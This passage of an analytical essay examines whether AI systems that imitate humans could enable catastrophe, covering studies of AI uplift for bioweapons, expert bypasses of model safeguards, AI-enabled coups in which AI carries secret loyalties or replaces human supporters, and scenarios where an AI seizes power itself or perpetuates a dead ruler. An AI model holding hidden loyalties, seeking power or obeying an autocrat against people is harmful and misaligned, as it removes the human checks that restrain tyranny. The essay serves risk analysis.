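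A reanalysis suggests that bad advice explains part of the weak result in the laboratory trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the AI group's notebooks and conversations for one task that combined planning with bench work. Of the group's 77 members, 12 succeeded. The original analysis implied that 56 had started from a workable plan, which would mean that only 21% of them could do the bench work. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used a workable plan in their final attempt, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%.

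The people who planned correctly may have been more able in general, so better advice might not have brought the others up to 41%. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the errors that misled the participants, so a trial with current models could have quite different results.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more broadly that security experts rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. That argument fits the reanalysis better than it fits Aum, which had years to practice and still failed. Machines may also do some of the manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the instruments. But people built, stocked and repaired the laboratory and interpreted some of the results.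 The demonstrations involved only DNA and other nucleic acids, without live cells or animals.

In all these studies, the AI acted as a helpful expert and didn't need to play a terrorist, so the most useful protections are those that stop an expert persona from helping with a weapon. The UK AI Security Institute found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. But for biological misuse, the time experts needed to get past them rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

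Human-level terrorism can cause serious harm short of catastrophe. To cause a catastrophe, an AI imitating a terrorist would need a weapon made from easily obtained materials, and either human accomplices or an automated laboratory that accepts strangers' orders without screening. Nothing in the record of human terrorism shows that these conditions hold today, but AI is reducing the need for expertise faster than it is reducing the other barriers.

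Extinction is much less likely. In the online discussion of the simple argument, Grilo answered Miller's remark about terrorists partly by pointing to past deaths from terrorism, which suggest an astronomically low probability of extinction. But those deaths are weak evidence about weapons that terrorists have never had. Grilo's stronger point is that a jihadist presumably wants more Muslims in the world, and an AI able to kill six billion selected people could surely help convert many of them instead. That leaves only the few groups whose goal is everyone's death, and even Aum expected its own members to survive.

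### Why rulers need supporters

Autocrats have already caused catastrophes with human-level abilities, but never alone. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, explains that every leader depends on a winning coalition, a set of supporters whose backing is enough to keep the leader in power. This coalition may be about half the voters in a democracy, or a few hundred generals, officials and relatives in a dictatorship.

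The leader picks the coalition from a larger pool, the selectorate, and keeps a small coalition loyal with private rewards such as money and posts. Suppose the coalition has 1,000 members and the selectorate has one million. If a member helps a rival to power and the rival then chooses a coalition freely, the member has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of a place in it. Most members will therefore stay loyal as long as the rewards continue.

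But when insiders do turn on the ruler, the ruler usually falls. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) examines how 303 dictators lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders, the people a dictator needs most, removed 205 of them (68%) in coups, while popular uprisings removed only 32.

An AI that imitates a dictator has no such coalition, and copying it a million times would only produce a million pretenders.

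### AI in place of supporters

AI might replace the people a would-be autocrat relies on. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) observes that armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants, so even dictators need many people to cooperate. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group could seize power without persuading anyone else to help.

Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could openly build AI workers and weapons that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that stay hidden while armies and ministries adopt the systems. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons development or hacking. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the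 leaders of the top AI projects, and that such a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

A plot is less likely to be exposed if obedient AI replaces most of the people in it. Suppose a plot needs 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of exposing it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If AI does the work of 45 of them, that chance rises to about 77%. Real plotters choose people they trust, but they sometimes misjudge them.

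Most of the scenarios in the report assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields, but replacing clerks, analysts and censors takes no more than human-level ability. Soldiers are harder to replace, because a plotter needs them to control the streets until drones or robots can do it.

One objection is that plotters would be taking a huge risk. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who use AI to seize power must trust it, because they cannot easily use other people to control it while overthrowing everyone else. If the AI has its own aims, the coup makes it easy for the AI to take power instead. This might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would go ahead, and an ordinary human coup could then end in a permanent loss of human control. The AI that took over would have to want power for itself, so it would be either a poor imitator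 or an imitator of someone very ambitious.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers prohibit their systems from helping with coups, check them for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions so that no single group controls those capabilities. Anthropic adopted part of this reasoning in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. There it notes that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed the cooperation of many people, and asks Claude to refuse to help, as a soldier or an official might. Such a rule limits outsiders and employees more than it limits the company's leaders, who could train a model without it.

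### Obeying an autocrat and imitating one

The objection from the worst humans is about an AI that imitates an autocrat. An AI that obeys an autocrat is a different and greater danger, because it supplies the obedient help that autocrats lack. Such an AI can have a mild and helpful character, and processing arrest lists looks much like processing any other list.

If AI workers instead imitated ordinary officials and soldiers faithfully, they would sometimes stall, leak or refuse, as people do. In the plot example, 45 AI workers that each imitated a different person would expose the plot about as often as 45 people would, so the chance of secrecy would fall back to 8%. If all 45 imitated the same person, they would probably act alike, and the plotters would need only one reliable person to imitate.

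An AI that imitates people might copy their reluctance to harm others, but that reluctance can be weak. In an experiment by the psychologist Stanley Milgram in the early 1960s, 26 of 40 participants gave what they believed were electric shocks up to the highest level because an experimenter told them to continue. Christopher Browning's history *Ordinary Men* (1992) follows a German reserve police battalion of about 500 middle-aged men. Before its first massacre of Jews in occupied Poland in 1942, the commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward.

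Ordinary people are therefore worth worrying about too, not only the worst ones. A regime needs a few people like its leader and thousands like these policemen, who were not rare and, as far as Browning could tell, had not been unusually cruel beforehand. An AI can learn their conduct by imitating typical people.

An imitated autocrat could gain power directly only if it already held some. Stalin rose largely through his post as general secretary of the Communist Party, which let him place allies in key jobs. Much of this was office work that a language model could do, and an AI with authority over appointments could pursue the same strategy. It would also have far more speeches, letters and biographies to learn from than an imitated terrorist would. But a user could not set this off with a prompt, because someone would have to give the AI that authority, and others would have to fail to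 notice or object while it filled posts with its allies. That could conceivably happen in an organization that gradually hands over management to AI.

### Could not, or did not want to

The simple argument relies on the fact that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity. In the 2024 discussion of Cohen and Hutter's draft, Matthew Barnett and Grilo argued about why this has never happened.

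Barnett agreed that imitators are probably safe but called the reasoning weak. He wrote that no human has taken total control because none has been able to, so we have no data on what people would do if they could. An imitator that somehow gained the ability might therefore use it. Barnett expected imitators to be safe because he doubted they would have godlike powers. He added that weakness is an unsound guarantee in the long run, since we could make any AI safe by keeping it weak.

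Grilo replied that very few people want that much power. Someone who received $10 million would be more likely to invest it for their family than to risk it pursuing $10 trillion, because extra wealth adds less and less to happiness. A good imitator would share this attitude and eventually stop seeking more. It would also gain power gradually, as humans do. One imitator would be unlikely to outgrow all the others, because there would be many of them and inventions have usually spread through the economy.

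Barnett agreed that diminishing returns would make imitators avoid very large risks. But he answered that plenty of people want wealth and power, and that they gain them gradually because they have no faster way. Some would take a faster way if they had one.

Grilo then narrowed the claim, saying that few people would want $10 trillion *without the broad consent of others*, and that people would not make an AI more capable if it expressed such a desire. Barnett thought many people would still want the money if they could keep and spend it. He would be very surprised if fewer than 1% did, and surprised if fewer than 10% did. He also said that his worry was about the long term, which removed some of the disagreement.

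History supports Barnett's explanation as it applies to people who already have great power. Alexander the Great turned back in India in 326 BC because his army refused to go farther. Napoleon and Hitler stopped expanding when other armies defeated them. Genghis Khan died on campaign, and his heirs continued his conquests. Modern presidents are a milder test. A 2020 study by Mila Versteeg and colleagues found that about a third of presidents who reached their term limits since 2000 tried to stay in office longer.

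The same figure means that about two-thirds did not try, and some rulers with far more power have given it up. The Roman dictator Sulla resigned, the emperor Diocletian retired, and George Washington gave up power twice. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to conquer the world. That is some evidence for Grilo's view, although the country had few bombs for most of that time and faced a huge Soviet army in Europe.

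People who reach the top have usually wanted to get there, so these rulers' conduct overstates how ambitious the average person is. Grilo may well be right about an imitator of the average person. But a user can ask an AI to imitate an ambitious person, and such people aren't rare by Barnett's estimates. If they start with a weight of 1%, a single sentence that provides 5 nats of evidence for them raises their share to about 60%.

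If a user has an AI imitate an ambitious person, the AI's usual lack of ambition gives little protection, and safety depends on its limited ability. Grilo's point about many competing imitators still helps, because competition limits what each one can do. The argument that people would not scale up a power-hungry AI helps less, because developers see the AI's average character and a user can choose a different one.

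Both thought that very few people would choose extinction. Grilo's reason was that people seek power partly to win praise, and nobody would be left to give it. This describes most tyrants, but it fits Hitler in defeat badly. In March 1945 he ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining bridges, factories and supplies, which would have deprived his own people of the means to live. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and many local officials obstructed the order. This was far from an attempt at extinction, but it suggests that the "very few" in the simple argument's second premise could include a ruler, and that the obstacle in this case was his subordinates.

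### Malevolent people in power

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann examine such rulers in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They define malevolence as high levels of psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and Machiavellianism (a cold readiness to manipulate others). They argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had many of these traits, and that people like them can worsen the long-term future by starting wars, blocking cooperation and making tyranny permanent. They worry less about impulsive criminals than about people who can hide their malevolence and plan for years, because those are the ones who reach high office.

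Althaus and Baumann's argument implies that people who are both malevolent and disciplined should count for more than their small share of the population. People don't gain political power at random, and a ruthless person may have a better chance of winning a struggle for it than a kind one. Users who select the most effective agent for a ruthless task would similarly push an AI imitator toward ruthlessness. Althaus and Baumann therefore suggest that AI developers avoid training conditions that favor malevolent traits. They also suggest reliable tests for malevolence in people who seek power.

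The historical part of the argument has weaknesses. Nobody examined these dictators with a clinical checklist, and it is easy to diagnose a man after learning what he did. Ideology, war and obedient institutions also mattered a great deal, and some very destructive policies had sincere supporters. But even if the claim is only partly true, an imitation of such a person would be a bad choice for any office with real power.

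People have seized lasting control of states many times, so doing it does not require superhuman ability. AI would make it easier mainly by replacing the supporters a would-be autocrat needs. This would require AI systems that obey one person, enough armed force that is either automated or loyal, and rivals without comparable AI. The AI would not need to imitate a dictator convincingly, and doing so would not be enough. Total control over humanity would take more power than any ruler has had. Extinction would also require a ruler who wanted it and subordinates who did not obstruct the order, as human subordinates might but obedient machines would not.

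Imitation could matter more after a seizure of power than before it, because a copy of the ruler would not die with him. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. If a regime's officials were ordered, and its weapons programmed, to keep obeying a faithful copy of the ruler, his death would no longer give successors the chance to make such changes.
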